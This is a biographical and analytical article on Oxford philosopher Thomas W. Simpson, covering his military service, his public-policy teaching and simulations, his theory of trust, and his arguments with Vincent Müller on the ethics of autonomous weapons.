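# Thomas W. Simpson: from the Royal Marines to philosophy and public policy at Oxford

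## Career and teaching: the Royal Marines, Cambridge and Oxford

Thomas (Tom) W. Simpson is a British philosopher at the University of Oxford who writes on trust, the ethics of war and the nature of freedom. Since 1 August 2025 he has been the Alfred Landecker Professor of Values and Public Policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and he is a Professorial Fellow of Wolfson College. He spent five years between his first and second degrees as an officer in the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy's commando force. Much of his work at Oxford is teaching people who hold, or will soon hold, public or military office.

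### Cambridge, the Marines and the move to Oxford

All three of Simpson's degrees are from Cambridge. His first-person University of Oxford profile, *Thomas Simpson*, lists a BA (1999–2002), an MPhil (2007–08) and a PhD (2008–2012), followed by a year as a Research Fellow at Sidney Sussex College. He was also an Affiliated Lecturer in the Faculty of Philosophy, according to *Dr Thomas Simpson*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The earliest articles on his publication list date from 2011, before he completed his doctorate. One is about trust and reputation online and the other is about robots and trust in war, and he has since returned to both subjects.

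Simpson served in the Royal Marines between his BA and his MPhil. A contributor note at *Seen & Unseen*, an online magazine he writes for, dates his service to 2002–07 and lists tours in Northern Ireland, Baghdad and Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Wadham College's *Tom Simpson* and the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Tom Simpson* list the same three places in nearly the same words, while *Tom Simpson* from Policy Exchange, a London think tank where he is an Associate Fellow, gives only the countries. All four biographies come from institutions he belongs to or outlets he writes for, and the shared wording suggests a common origin, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. They give no rank, no unit and no account of what he did on any of the tours.

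In 2013 he moved to Oxford as Associate Professor of Philosophy and Public Policy, according to the bookseller Abbey's author note for his 2023 book. He also became a Senior Research Fellow of Wadham College. He has held visiting positions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, but his biographies don't give dates for them. In 2017 BBC Radio 3 and the Arts and Humanities Research Council chose him as one of ten New Generation Thinkers, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Tom Simpson*. The scheme brings academics' research to a radio audience.

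Simpson is also an Associate Editor of *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which published his two papers on republican theories of freedom. In May 2024 the journal's executive, associate and advisory editors and its entire editorial board resigned together. In a statement carried by the philosophy news site Daily Nous (2024), they argued that commercial publishing serves the purposes of scholarly journals badly. They left the publisher, Wiley, to start an open-access journal with the Open Library of Humanities. Simpson most likely joined the team that replaced them. An older biography, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Tom Simpson* (2024 or later), does not mention his editorship, but Wolfson College's *Wolfson welcomes new Governing Body Fellow* (2025) does.

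Some sources still give his old job title. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, where he sits on the steering committee, lists him as an associate professor at the Blavatnik School and a Senior Research Fellow at Wadham.

### The School and the Landecker chair

Oxford founded the Blavatnik School in 2010 with an initial £75 million from Leonard Blavatnik, and the School admitted its first 38 students in 2012. Its main degree is the one-year Master of Public Policy (MPP). According to the School's annual report for 2025–26, *Leading at a time of uncertainty*, almost 1,500 people applied for around 140 places. The 141 students who arrived came from 63 countries, and 76 per cent had full scholarships. They were aged 21 to 50 and included military officers, human rights activists, central bankers and speechwriters. The School also runs a small research master's degree, a doctorate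 and short executive courses for serving officials.

In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), Jonathan Wolff, Simpson's predecessor in the chair, discussed why such a school needs philosophers. He observed that many schools of public policy teach cost-benefit analysis as if it were free of values. But deciding which costs and benefits to count requires a judgment about what matters. Officials can accept the values in use or argue about whether they are the right ones. For Wolff, the point of teaching philosophy is to show students that they face this choice and to give them a better vocabulary for discussing it.

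The Blavatnik School of Government launched the chair on 27 January 2020, Holocaust Remembrance Day, with Wolff as its first holder. It is named after Alfred Landecker, who died after the Gestapo deported him in 1942 from his home in Mannheim to a ghetto in occupied Poland. His daughter Emilie had three children with the industrialist Albert Reimann Jr. *Persecution and protection*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that Reimann described himself as an "unconditional follower" of Nazi race theory and that the family firm used forced labour. After learning of this past, the Reimann family set up the Alfred Landecker Foundation, which funds the Oxford programme. The programme also includes a postdoctoral fellowship, a doctoral fellowship and an annual memorial lecture, which Anne Applebaum gave in 2026.

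When the University of Oxford advertised the post in July 2024, it asked for a scholar whose research would help secure democratic institutions and draw lessons from the Holocaust and the collapse of the 1930s. It also wanted someone who had built successful degree courses and practical short programmes for senior officials. Simpson's record closely fits the second requirement. His published work addresses the first more through political philosophy than through the history of the period.

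The Blavatnik School of Government announced the appointment before its start in August 2025. Simpson said at the time that free societies need strengthening at home and securing against threats from abroad. Silke Muelherr, co-chief executive of the foundation, welcomed him and mentioned the West's renewed attention to military preparedness. At the launch in 2020, the stated theme was the persecution and protection of minorities, so her remark suggests that the foundation now sees defence as part of the same subject.

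### Teaching on the Master of Public Policy

Simpson co-teaches Foundations, a core MPP course on the moral and political questions that arise in making policy. He also teaches on Policy Challenge II, in which students apply the whole year's material to one crisis. The Oxford Social Sciences Division's *Winners of Teaching Excellence Awards 2025 announced* (2025) describes a version that his colleague Ciaran Martin led, in which the class worked through a global cybersecurity emergency and then spent two days negotiating a treaty on the governance of cyberspace.

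Simpson was co-director of the whole degree for two years, including in May 2024. By August 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government no longer listed this post among his roles and described him as Co-Chair of Executive Programmes. In 2022–23 he won a Teaching Excellence Award from Oxford's Social Sciences Division. The division's *Winners of Teaching Excellence Awards announced* lists him as one of three winners in the category for individuals and teams.

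His best-known teaching exercise is *Red Alert*, a simulation of a crisis on the Korean peninsula. The University of Oxford's *Teaching the World's Future Leaders* (2024) describes how it runs. In the weeks beforehand, students study the history of the conflict and the politics, economies and interests of the United States, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and North Korea. Twenty-four hours before the start, they receive confidential instructions and learn their roles. One student from Northern Ireland played the chief of staff to the American president. Students learn what the crisis is only when the exercise begins.

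Each country's team then works from its own situation room, decorated with flags and portraits of the national leader and stocked with appropriate snacks. An Exercise Control Team of teaching staff, including a former assistant director of the International Monetary Fund and a professional diplomat, presents each team with new events that require an immediate diplomatic, economic, military or intelligence response. Each team's actions change the options open to the others. The events are fictional but resemble real ones, such as North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens or gunfire in the Demilitarised Zone. The exercise ends with a breaking-news broadcast.

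In *How immersive role-plays and simulations prepare leaders for real-world challenges*, Oenone Kubie bases the case for these exercises largely on the psychologist Gary Klein's research in the 1980s. Klein found that firefighters with little time and incomplete information act on patterns they recognise from experience and do not reason through the options. If ministers and officials decide in the same way, a practice crisis gives them patterns to recognise later. Extending Klein's finding from firefighters to governments is plausible, but it relies on analogy. Kubie also cites later research in which students who learned this way were better at applying theory and working in teams.

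The evidence on *Red Alert* itself comes from student reports. Erik, from Ukraine, concluded that negotiators should be ready to pursue moderate goals, because maximal ones can backfire. His comment is more specific and informative than most of the feedback the School has published, which is general praise. Nobody appears to have measured whether students who took part in the exercise handle real crises any better.

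The simulation won the Innovative Teaching and Assessment Award at Oxford's Vice-Chancellor's Awards on 8 May 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Announcing the winners of the Vice-Chancellor's Awards 2024* (2024), the competition drew 250 entries in 11 categories. It was a team prize. Simpson had the idea and led the work, and the Blavatnik School of Government credits Kubie, Sarah McAra and Vibhuti Gour, of its Case Centre on Public Leadership, with developing the exercise with him. Other schools of public policy can download the materials for free.

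### Courses for officials and soldiers

Simpson directs the Rising Public Leaders Programme, an intensive week-long course in Oxford for public servants preparing for senior posts. In May 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government ran it for the fifth time, with 34 participants from 25 countries, and high demand led the School to schedule a second group for September. According to the School's *Rising Public Leaders Programme*, participants work through a case on the development of 5G networks, practise negotiating with several governments and commercial interests at once, and test ways of countering biases such as overconfidence and the sunk-cost fallacy. They also compare radical with incremental reform of public bodies.

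One strand of the week is integrity, which Simpson also teaches on the School's executive courses, in sessions on Integrity in Public Life for senior civil servants and politicians. On the Rising Public Leaders Programme, the integrity sessions aim to give participants a stronger moral language for the pressures of office, much as Wolff wanted for the master's students. They cover why integrity is hard to recognise, what clouds people's ethical decisions, and how a single misjudgement can do a leader lasting damage.

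The Military Leadership and Judgment Programme is closer to Simpson's earlier career. In the Blavatnik School of Government's 2023–24 annual report, the dean, Ngaire Woods, introduced him as a former Royal Marine and said the programme's task was to reconcile what succeeds on the battlefield with the ethical and legal limits that societies place on military decisions. His current School biography lists him as the programme's director. *Fostering Leadership and Professional Judgment for Battlefield Success*, the programme's own page in 2026, does not mention him. It lists three associated scholars, including Janina Dill, who holds the School's chair in global security.

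The two main courses are a five-day course for troop commanders, who are junior officers, and a two-day course for mid-level commanders. The five-day course counts towards professional development for UK service personnel. Both groups spend much of their time on cases, in which an instructor presents a realistic decision, leads the discussion without prescribing an answer, and debriefs them afterwards. A typical day might cover public attitudes to the use of force and the risks and promise of new defence technologies, and include an exercise in professional judgment.

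Other modules cover negotiation, the psychology of decisions under stress, and foreign policy. The foreign policy module starts with rational choice theory, a standard model of how people choose the best means to their ends, and then examines real uses of force that the model fails to predict. The School also holds one-day sessions on topics such as new technologies, each with a panel of four to six experts, and offers fellowships in which officers pursue their own project with Oxford faculty.

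The programme spends five days on junior officers partly because their decisions can have consequences far beyond the immediate fight. They also go on to become the senior commanders, so the standards they form early spread through the force. The programme explicitly aims to reduce the risk of misconduct, among other things. The School has published no figures on whether it does so, and because the work with military institutions is deliberately discreet, outsiders have little evidence to judge it by.

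Simpson's research has consistently dealt with trust, war and freedom. He has worked on trust the longest, and edited a volume of essays on it with the philosopher Paul Faulkner before writing his own book. His main co-author on war is Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, with whom he wrote about autonomous weapons. He has mostly written alone on freedom, but he produced a policy report on academic freedom with Remi Adekoya and the political scientist Eric Kaufmann.

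## Trust: when it is justified, and whether robot armies could earn it

Simpson's fullest work on the subject is his book *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023). He argues that you should normally trust people only as far as your evidence suggests they will prove trustworthy, and yet that someone's word is normally enough to settle the matter. Many philosophers have thought these claims conflict, but Simpson thinks social norms make both true.

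### Why he does not define trust

Philosophers have mostly asked what trust is. For Russell Hardin, trusting someone is just believing them trustworthy. Annette Baier tied trust to dependence on another's good will, and Richard Holton tied it to being ready to resent the other person for letting you down. *The Value of Trust*, the opening chapter of Simpson's book (2023), offers counterexamples to all three. A shopkeeper can trust a convicted thief to run the till without believing he is honest. A patient can trust a doctor who plainly finds her irritating. A two-year-old trusts her father to make breakfast, though she has no idea what he owes her.

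He concludes that the word "trust" does not name a single attitude. People use it for beliefs, feelings, decisions, actions and whole relationships, and a dispute over which of these is really trust soon becomes a dispute about English. He had already argued this in "What is Trust?" (2012), where he proposed that the various uses grew from one root notion, reliance on other people's free cooperation. The book keeps that idea, but its argument does not depend on it. A definition loose enough to cover every case would not help anyone decide whom to trust, so he asks "why should I trust?" instead.

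Between the article and the book, Simpson and Paul Faulkner edited *The Philosophy of Trust* (2017), a collection of fifteen essays. In it, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argued that openly relying on someone can make that person more dependable. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton argued that trusting a person, as one trusts a friend, is more basic than trusting them to do a particular thing. The Blavatnik School of Government's list of Simpson's publications gives the title of his own chapter as "Trust and Evidence" and includes a later exchange with Pettit and Frank Lovett on trust and freedom.

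### Two ways in which trust matters

Simpson calls trust an "agency multiplier" because it helps people get things done, much as artillery and engineers multiply the fighting power of infantry. You can also make people reliable by threatening or deceiving them, but then you have to guard them or stay vigilant against discovery, and both methods fail once the victim escapes or sees through the trick. He cites a large body of survey research in which people who say that most others can be trusted tend to be healthier and happier, and countries with many such people tend to have faster economic growth. Much of this evidence is correlational, and one of the studies he cites found that too much trust lowers a person's income.

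Trust also expresses respect. If you ask a stranger the way to the station, thank him, and then ask the woman beside him the same question, you have insulted him. Between friends, trust is also part of the friendship itself.

These two kinds of value give different kinds of reason to trust. If you care about the outcome, you need grounds for believing that the person will do what you trust them to do. The good that your trust would do for the relationship is also a reason to trust, however likely the person is to let you down. Sometimes these reasons conflict. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, there are plausible rumours that the doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe, and his friend Dorothea refuses to suspend judgment. Doubting him would mean repudiating the friendship, but by believing him she risks being wrong.

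### A loan on a promise

Suppose Sam asks his colleague Ruth to lend him £300 and promises to repay it on Friday. Ruth's rent is due on Saturday. On Simpson's view, she should lend him the money only if all the evidence she has makes it sufficiently likely that he will repay it. Because she needs the money for rent, repayment is her overriding concern, and she should ignore other considerations, such as Sam's hurt feelings if she refuses. If she could easily spare the money and wanted to rebuild a friendship damaged by an earlier unpaid loan, she might reasonably lend it even if Sam seemed unlikely to repay it. Simpson regards the repair of trust after betrayal as the main exception to his rule.

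Some philosophers object that a person who consults the evidence isn't really trusting. Simpson replies that Ruth can draw on what she already knows about Sam and still trust him. He accepts that looking for new evidence, for example by ringing Sam's former flatmates, undermines trust.

A rival group of theories, which Simpson calls "second-personal", holds that the promise itself gives Ruth a reason to trust Sam, even if she hardly knows him. On this view, Sam has offered her his assurance, and she would be refusing it if she weighed his reliability instead. Philosophers often cite Elizabeth Anscombe for the related idea that a hearer can wrong a speaker by not believing him. In a short piece that Zeringue (2023) published as *Thomas W. Simpson's "Trust"*, Simpson reported that he had checked the citation and found Anscombe much less sure of this than her admirers. He thinks the idea is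 probably false. We may take offence when others don't trust us, but it is unclear that we have any right to, and what matters is that we are trustworthy.

His main objection is that the second-personal theories confuse accepting a promise with believing that the other person will keep it. When Ruth accepts Sam's promise, she acknowledges that he is now obliged to pay her £300 on Friday, but it doesn't follow that he will.

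Norms of trustworthiness, the shared social rules that people should do what they are trusted to do, are meant to close this gap. Simpson calls such a norm embedded when most people comply with it and the social pressures to comply are at least as strong as those against. Pozzi quotes this definition in her review, *On the normality of trust* (2024). In Ruth's office, say, people repay small loans. Anyone who didn't would lose face, and most would feel ashamed anyway. Sam's promise then puts him under an obligation and, because people there nearly always honour such obligations, gives Ruth good evidence that he will repay her. She can take his word without enquiry, and her trust still follows the evidence.

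Simpson makes three claims with the word "normally". Practices of trust serve to get us to trust the trustworthy, partly by inducing people to be trustworthy. Because those practices persist, it is rational to trust by default when someone invites it. Where the norms are well embedded, people will seldom have reason to revise that default.

If Ruth and Sam worked somewhere where half of all such loans went unpaid and nobody thought worse of the defaulter, Sam's promise would bind him just as firmly, but it would give Ruth very little evidence that he would repay her on Friday. She would need evidence about Sam in particular, such as a record of earlier repayments, or she would need to lend less. Sam may well be honest. Simpson treats trustworthiness as a virtue, a steady disposition to recognise one's commitments and act on them, and individuals can have it even in bad surroundings, though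 it takes more work there to find out who they are.

Simpson's claim that trust based on evidence shows more respect than trust that goes beyond it fits poorly with the rest of his account. His reason is that Ruth, in trusting on evidence, judges Sam's competence and good faith favourably. But if she lends because people in this office repay their debts, the compliment is mostly to the office. Simpson could answer that the norm works through each person's conscience, so that expecting Sam to comply includes thinking him decent. That seems right when people repay mainly out of conscience, but when they repay because they fear gossip, Ruth's trust shows Sam little respect.

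### Cultures of trust and faith in God

The Blavatnik School of Government announced that the book would offer insights into how societies might reverse a decline in trust. In Simpson's account, the spread of trust depends on what people assume about each other. If everyone assumes that everyone else approves of keeping promises, that assumption helps lead enough people to approve of it. Presumably the reverse can also happen, and a norm could collapse because people wrongly came to think that nobody else cared about it. Reformers could therefore try to change these assumptions, though doing so among millions of people would be hard. Simpson singles out egoism as possibly the most dangerous idea for a culture of trust, because egoists deny that norms of trustworthiness have any authority over self-interest. He has since written about trust and the rule of law in a 2024 essay, to which the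 philosopher Onora O'Neill replied.

The last chapter is about trust in God. In a companion article, *Faith as Trust* (2023), Simpson defends the Protestant Reformers' view that faith consists in trusting God's promises, and that this trust involves believing certain doctrines. In the book, he holds that trust in God does not strictly require belief, but that a Christian's trust nearly always includes belief in the core of Christian teaching. Someone can doubt whether a particular message comes from God and still trust God, but Simpson thinks a Christian cannot doubt the messages at the centre of the faith in this way.

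A reviewer in *Philosophy in Review* (2025) was struck that Simpson seems to assume people can choose their beliefs, since he writes that Christians "should recognise" certain scriptures as divine. The charge isn't decisive, because we can say that a juror should recognise where the evidence points without implying that jurors believe things at will. It is harder to say what the believer's evidence would be. Ruth can rely on a long record of colleagues paying each other back, but the believer has no comparable group of promisers to go by.

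### What the reviewers found missing

Pozzi admires the book and thinks Simpson succeeds in showing that trust based on evidence can also express respect, but she criticizes him for neglecting distrust. Because of structural inequality, some people find that others do not normally keep commitments to them. She thinks Simpson mentions this only in passing and otherwise treats those who trust as socially much alike.

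Simpson can partly answer this because he ties norms to particular settings, so his theory already implies that people whom others routinely let down are rational to be wary. But he defines an embedded norm by how many people comply, without considering whom they comply with. Ruth's colleagues might reliably repay each other but routinely fail to repay the cleaners. The norm would count as embedded in that office, yet a cleaner would be mistaken to trust a promise made there. To deal with this, Simpson would have to specify the groups between which a norm holds, a change that seems compatible with his theory.

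The effect of distrust on the person distrusted is a bigger problem for him. If Ruth refuses Sam a loan out of prejudice, Simpson can say that she has misread her evidence. But if people from Sam's neighbourhood really do default more often, and Ruth knows nothing else about him, an honest Sam goes without the loan because of what his neighbours did. Many people would say that she has wronged him. Simpson will find it hard to agree, because he doubts that anyone has a right to feel offended at not being trusted.

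The 2025 reviewer found Simpson's terms unclear, asking whether trust "beyond the evidence" means trusting before you have gathered any evidence, trusting on too little, or ignoring what you have. Simpson defines it as trust that responds solely or mainly to interpersonal reasons, which can include any of these. In another of his examples, from *Les Misérables*, Bishop Myriel gives his silver to a man who has just robbed him, despite strong evidence against trusting him. The reviewer also asked how much evidence is sufficient, which is a stronger objection. In "Trustworthiness and Moral Character" (2013), Simpson argued that we may presume people are decent when decency is common and a mistake would not matter much. This suggests that we need more evidence when more is at stake, which is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a four-in-five chance of repayment is good enough for Ruth when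 her rent depends on it.

### Robots in a counter-insurgency

Simpson had applied his ideas about trust to machines long before the book. "Robots, Trust and War" (2011), for which Microsoft Research Cambridge provided funding, is about counter-insurgency, where fighters hide among civilians and an army cannot win without the civilians' trust. He argued that an army made up wholly or very largely of autonomous robots would struggle to gain it. (Whether robots may permissibly kill, and how far a commander should trust an AI system's advice, are questions he took up in later work.)

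Simpson argued that civilians can't specify in advance everything a patrol ought to avoid, so they have to rely on soldiers having the good character to care about the right things and act sensibly. Robots follow rules, he thought, and rules give perverse results in situations that nobody foresaw. If engineers did build a robot that acted from good motives, people would form attachments to it and hold it responsible for what it did. Sending it to die would then be no better than sending a person, and using robots would no longer have a moral advantage.

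The other part concerns the government that sends them. Robots are expendable, so a government that deploys only robots loses little by withdrawing. A villager who informs on the insurgents could be killed if the army leaves, and an army that risks no lives of its own gives her little reason to believe it will stay. Simpson welcomed this conclusion because casualties discourage governments from fighting except as a last resort, a long-standing requirement of just war theory, the tradition of thought about when going to war is justified and who may be attacked in it.

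A reply in *Ethics and Information Technology* (2019) rejected both parts. Its author accepted, for the sake of argument, that winning over civilians helps to win such wars, but mentioned that other scholars find strikingly little evidence for it. Simpson's whole case depends on that premise, and neither he nor his critic defends it.

The critic pointed out that civilians can hardly judge character even in human soldiers. Military discipline hides a soldier's motives, and his values may be remote from those of the village. A conscientious soldier might also refuse to do what the villagers want, such as shooting insurgents on sight. Most of us trust a regular mechanic because he is competent and has a job to do, without examining his character, and a robot might earn this limited kind of trust.

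The critic wins most of this argument, and Simpson's later work supports the critic's side. In the 2023 book, Simpson says that when outcomes are what matter, the trustworthiness we look for is at first just reliability, almost regardless of motive. But his point about unforeseen situations still holds, because a patrol's job, unlike a mechanic's, has no clear limits. The critic noted that machine-learning systems no longer follow only rules written by programmers, so Simpson's picture of a robot is out of date. Even so, a villager still cannot tell what such a machine will do in a situation that is new to it. She may not know what a nervous nineteen-year-old soldier from abroad will do either, and to that extent Simpson's objection applies to foreign armies of any kind.

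His claim that losing a trustworthy robot would be as bad as losing a person is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that anything that can be trusted has full moral status. There is no obvious reason to rule out the critic's suggestion that moral status comes in degrees, so that a machine could be loyal within a narrow role and still matter less than a human being.

The critic added that people trust machines with very little reason. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly repeated their own phrases back to them, believed that it understood them, and its creator found his secretary confiding in it. This does not directly refute Simpson, who was talking about rational trust. But a campaign depends on whom the villagers actually trust, rationally or not, and the evidence on that point favours the critic. It is less clear how long such trust would last after a robot had killed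 the wrong person.

On commitment, the critic observed that politicians face less pressure at home to withdraw a force that takes no casualties, so it might stay longer. Civilians might even resent a government that held back its most capable machines. Both are possible, but neither the critic nor Simpson has evidence from the field. Simpson is still partly right, because a government that accepts the risk of casualties shows a resolve that is hard to fake. A government that sent only robots would have to show its resolve in another way, perhaps by spending money or putting a small number of troops in exposed positions. His premises therefore support only the weaker conclusion that an all-robot force would start at a disadvantage in winning trust, which it might overcome. His point about last resort is unaffected, since it assumes only that wars are easier to start when a government risks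 fewer of its own soldiers.

Simpson has since returned to trust and machines as one of fifteen co-authors from several disciplines. In *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (2025), Krueger, Riedl and colleagues reviewed more than 34,000 research articles on trust and found that almost 99 per cent left out the perspectives of institutional stakeholders such as developers, policymakers and the public. They propose that researchers work with these groups as equal partners on problems ranging from misinformation to warfare.

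## War: autonomous weapons and AI advice to commanders

Simpson asked in 2011 whether civilians could trust an army of robots. He later considered whether robots may kill at all, writing with Vincent C. Müller, who was then at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and has since moved to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, which he wrote alone, Müller argued that such weapons would probably reduce human suffering and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

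An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, printed in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2016, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend these weapons on narrower grounds than most other supporters do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for instance, had argued that robots are justified if using them leads to fewer deaths than using human soldiers would. Just war theory, however, gives non-combatants, the people who take no part in the fighting, a right not to be deliberately attacked, even when an attack would save more people overall. Simpson and Müller accept this framework because their main opponent argues from it too.

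### Sparrow's trilemma and the child soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers deliberately, not through a malfunction. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial when a machine does it. The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander sent it out, but an officer is not responsible when a subordinate disobeys orders. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If engineers built one that could suffer, its life would have moral value, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a person.

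Sparrow concluded that these weapons create a responsibility gap, because they do harm for which we can hold no one responsible. He thought this ruled them out, since we owe it even to our enemies that someone should answer for their deaths, and we treat them like vermin if no one does. He accepted that any war includes accidents that are nobody's fault, and objected only to weapons that typically kill without anyone being responsible. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who are old enough to act for reasons but too young to answer for what they do.

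Simpson and Müller agree that such gaps in responsibility exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed the British toddler James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers create such a gap. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around northern Uganda, armed them and led them into attacks, so he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings. Someone is also responsible when the activity is permissible. For example, a parent who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, and is responsible for any crash that results. Anyone who armed a nearly autonomous robot would likewise be responsible for the harm it caused.

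This answers Sparrow only where deploying the robot is negligent. Kony is guilty because nobody should give a child a rifle. Suppose a robot has outperformed soldiers through years of testing, and then bombs the surrendering column. Its commander seems more like an examiner who passed a driver in good faith than like Kony. But the driver is responsible for her own crashes, and a robot cannot be responsible for what it does. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives a better reason for holding the commander responsible. She sends the robot out knowing that it may do something nobody foresaw, so she is responsible for imposing that risk, even if she could not have predicted the particular killing.

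### The bridge and the blameworthiness gap

Simpson and Müller also discuss risk, starting from how we already divide responsibility for dangerous structures. They call the reliability that morality or law requires of an engineered system its tolerance level. A bridge, for example, might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, and survive a magnitude 5 earthquake. The tolerance level depends on the system's cost and value, and on how much harm a failure would do and to whom.

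If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. If she followed regulations that were too lax, and had no way of knowing, the responsibility is public. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

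Some failures can be detected only from statistics. Suppose the anti-malarial drug mefloquine is acceptable only if it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One man's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that standard. The company that sells it is responsible for his hallucinations, because it knows the drug can cause them, and it may owe him compensation. But if the drug meets the standard, the company has done what morality requires and deserves no blame. This is a blameworthiness gap, a harm for which no one deserves blame, though someone may still be responsible for the system that caused it.

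A robot's tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Governments would have to set and enforce the standard, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the robot only within its limits. Anyone who failed to do so would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the standard allowed one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, and a robot that met it killed a farmer, nobody would have acted wrongly, even though the farmer had a right to live. Simpson and Müller compare this with diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, which overrides the one person's right but may still be permissible.

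*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on this account of responsibility to argue that blame for a robot's mistakes will fall on different people in different cases, such as the operator or a contractor. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, lists the account among the attempts to answer Sparrow, but explores the more radical idea that the robots themselves might be responsible.

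### Who bears the risk

The case depends on whether morality permits any such failures. The argument for demanding perfection is that robots shift danger from soldiers to non-combatants. If country B sends robots to fight in country A, B's soldiers are safe, but A's non-combatants face a new risk that they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller compare these non-combatants to pedestrians in a *Wind in the Willows* world where only Toads have cars, and where someone, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car hits a Mole.

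To find out what makes it unfair to shift risk, they take two policies from the philosopher James Lenman, E and F, and add two of their own. Each applies to 20 million people who start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
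| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. Lenman holds that those who impose risks must take precautions for each person's safety, and must be able to justify them to each person. The unlucky million could reasonably reject F. Nobody could object to G on that ground, because half the people escape the danger and the rest are twice as safe as before. H results in the same number of deaths as G but spreads the risk equally, and Simpson and Müller would require it if it were available.

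Simpson and Müller liken robots to G. B's soldiers are the people who escape the danger, and A's non-combatants are the other ten million, provided that robots make them safer. The baseline is the same war fought by human soldiers, since peace is not an option. They call the non-combatants' risk of unjust death from an all-human force r1, and their risk from a force that includes robots r2. If r2 is lower, the non-combatants benefit, just as villagers benefit from a dam that is less likely to burst than the river was to flood. H is unavailable because the technology removes the risk to B's soldiers but cannot do the same for A's civilians. Rejecting G because its benefits are unequal would mean refusing to rescue anyone unless you could rescue everyone, which would have ruled out Oskar Schindler's rescues.

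Robots must therefore meet two conditions. They must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would (r2 < r1), and that risk must be as low as technology allows. B may not protect its own soldiers by endangering A's civilians, however many soldiers it would save. A robot slightly safer than a human soldier fails the second condition if engineers could feasibly have built a safer one.

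The argument works for A's non-combatants as a group, but Lenman's principle protects individuals. Simpson and Müller imagine robots hunting the pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State used in Syria and Iraq. If the software sometimes mistook a load of pipes for a gun, plumbers could be in more danger than before while their neighbours were in less, which is the same problem as with policy F. To satisfy their own principle, Simpson and Müller would have to require a lower risk for every group of non-combatants that the weapon might affect differently, which is much harder to test.

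Simpson and Müller leave open how often robots would meet their conditions. They thought the easiest cases were in the air, under water, in space and in nearly empty country, but they also expected that within a decade robots could pick out armoured vehicles crossing into eastern Ukraine. Leveringhaus, who does not discuss their paper, thinks that using autonomous weapons is, with few exceptions, reckless. He worries that an autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, or that a robot that learns from experience might treat all children as threats after one of them threw a rock at it. If he is right, r2 is higher than r1 in most places where armies now fight, and Simpson and Müller's own conditions forbid the weapons there. His exceptions, such as extremely remote areas, are close to their easy cases, so the disagreement is mostly about how well the machines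 work.

This is difficult to measure. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, we cannot directly compare a machine's reliability with a human being's, because the machine's reliability depends on who is using it and where, so we should instead compare people who have autonomous weapons with people who don't. Simpson and Müller's definitions already do this, since r1 and r2 are the risks from two whole forces. But a weapon's laboratory score cannot show that r2 is lower, and a regulator who must license the weapon before its first war may have little other evidence.

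### Horror, respect and mercy

Some people will object that the idea of a machine hunting you is horrible in a way that the idea of a soldier shooting you is not, and that many might accept a higher risk of death to avoid it. Simpson and Müller find this plausible, and compare it to shoppers who would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax. But they expect the horror to fade with familiarity, as reluctance to use self-checkout machines did.

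Simpson and Müller give a similar reply to the objection that killing by robot is disrespectful. Thomas Nagel held that anything we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be directed at them as persons. Sparrow suggested in 2007 that killing by robot fails this test, and later built a fuller argument on Nagel's idea in *Robots and Respect*. Simpson and Müller answer that convention helps decide what counts as disrespect. Artillery crews kill people indirectly and in large numbers, and hardly anyone now considers this less respectful than fighting face to face. In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves likewise hold that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is an illusion.

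The comparison with artillery is more convincing than the appeal to familiarity. People can get used to things that are wrong, and the people who matter most here live in country A. We cannot infer from the habits of British shoppers how a family there will regard the machine that killed their son. But if firing a shell that kills whoever is in a trench is compatible with respect, it is hard to see why sending a robot to attack the same trench is not.

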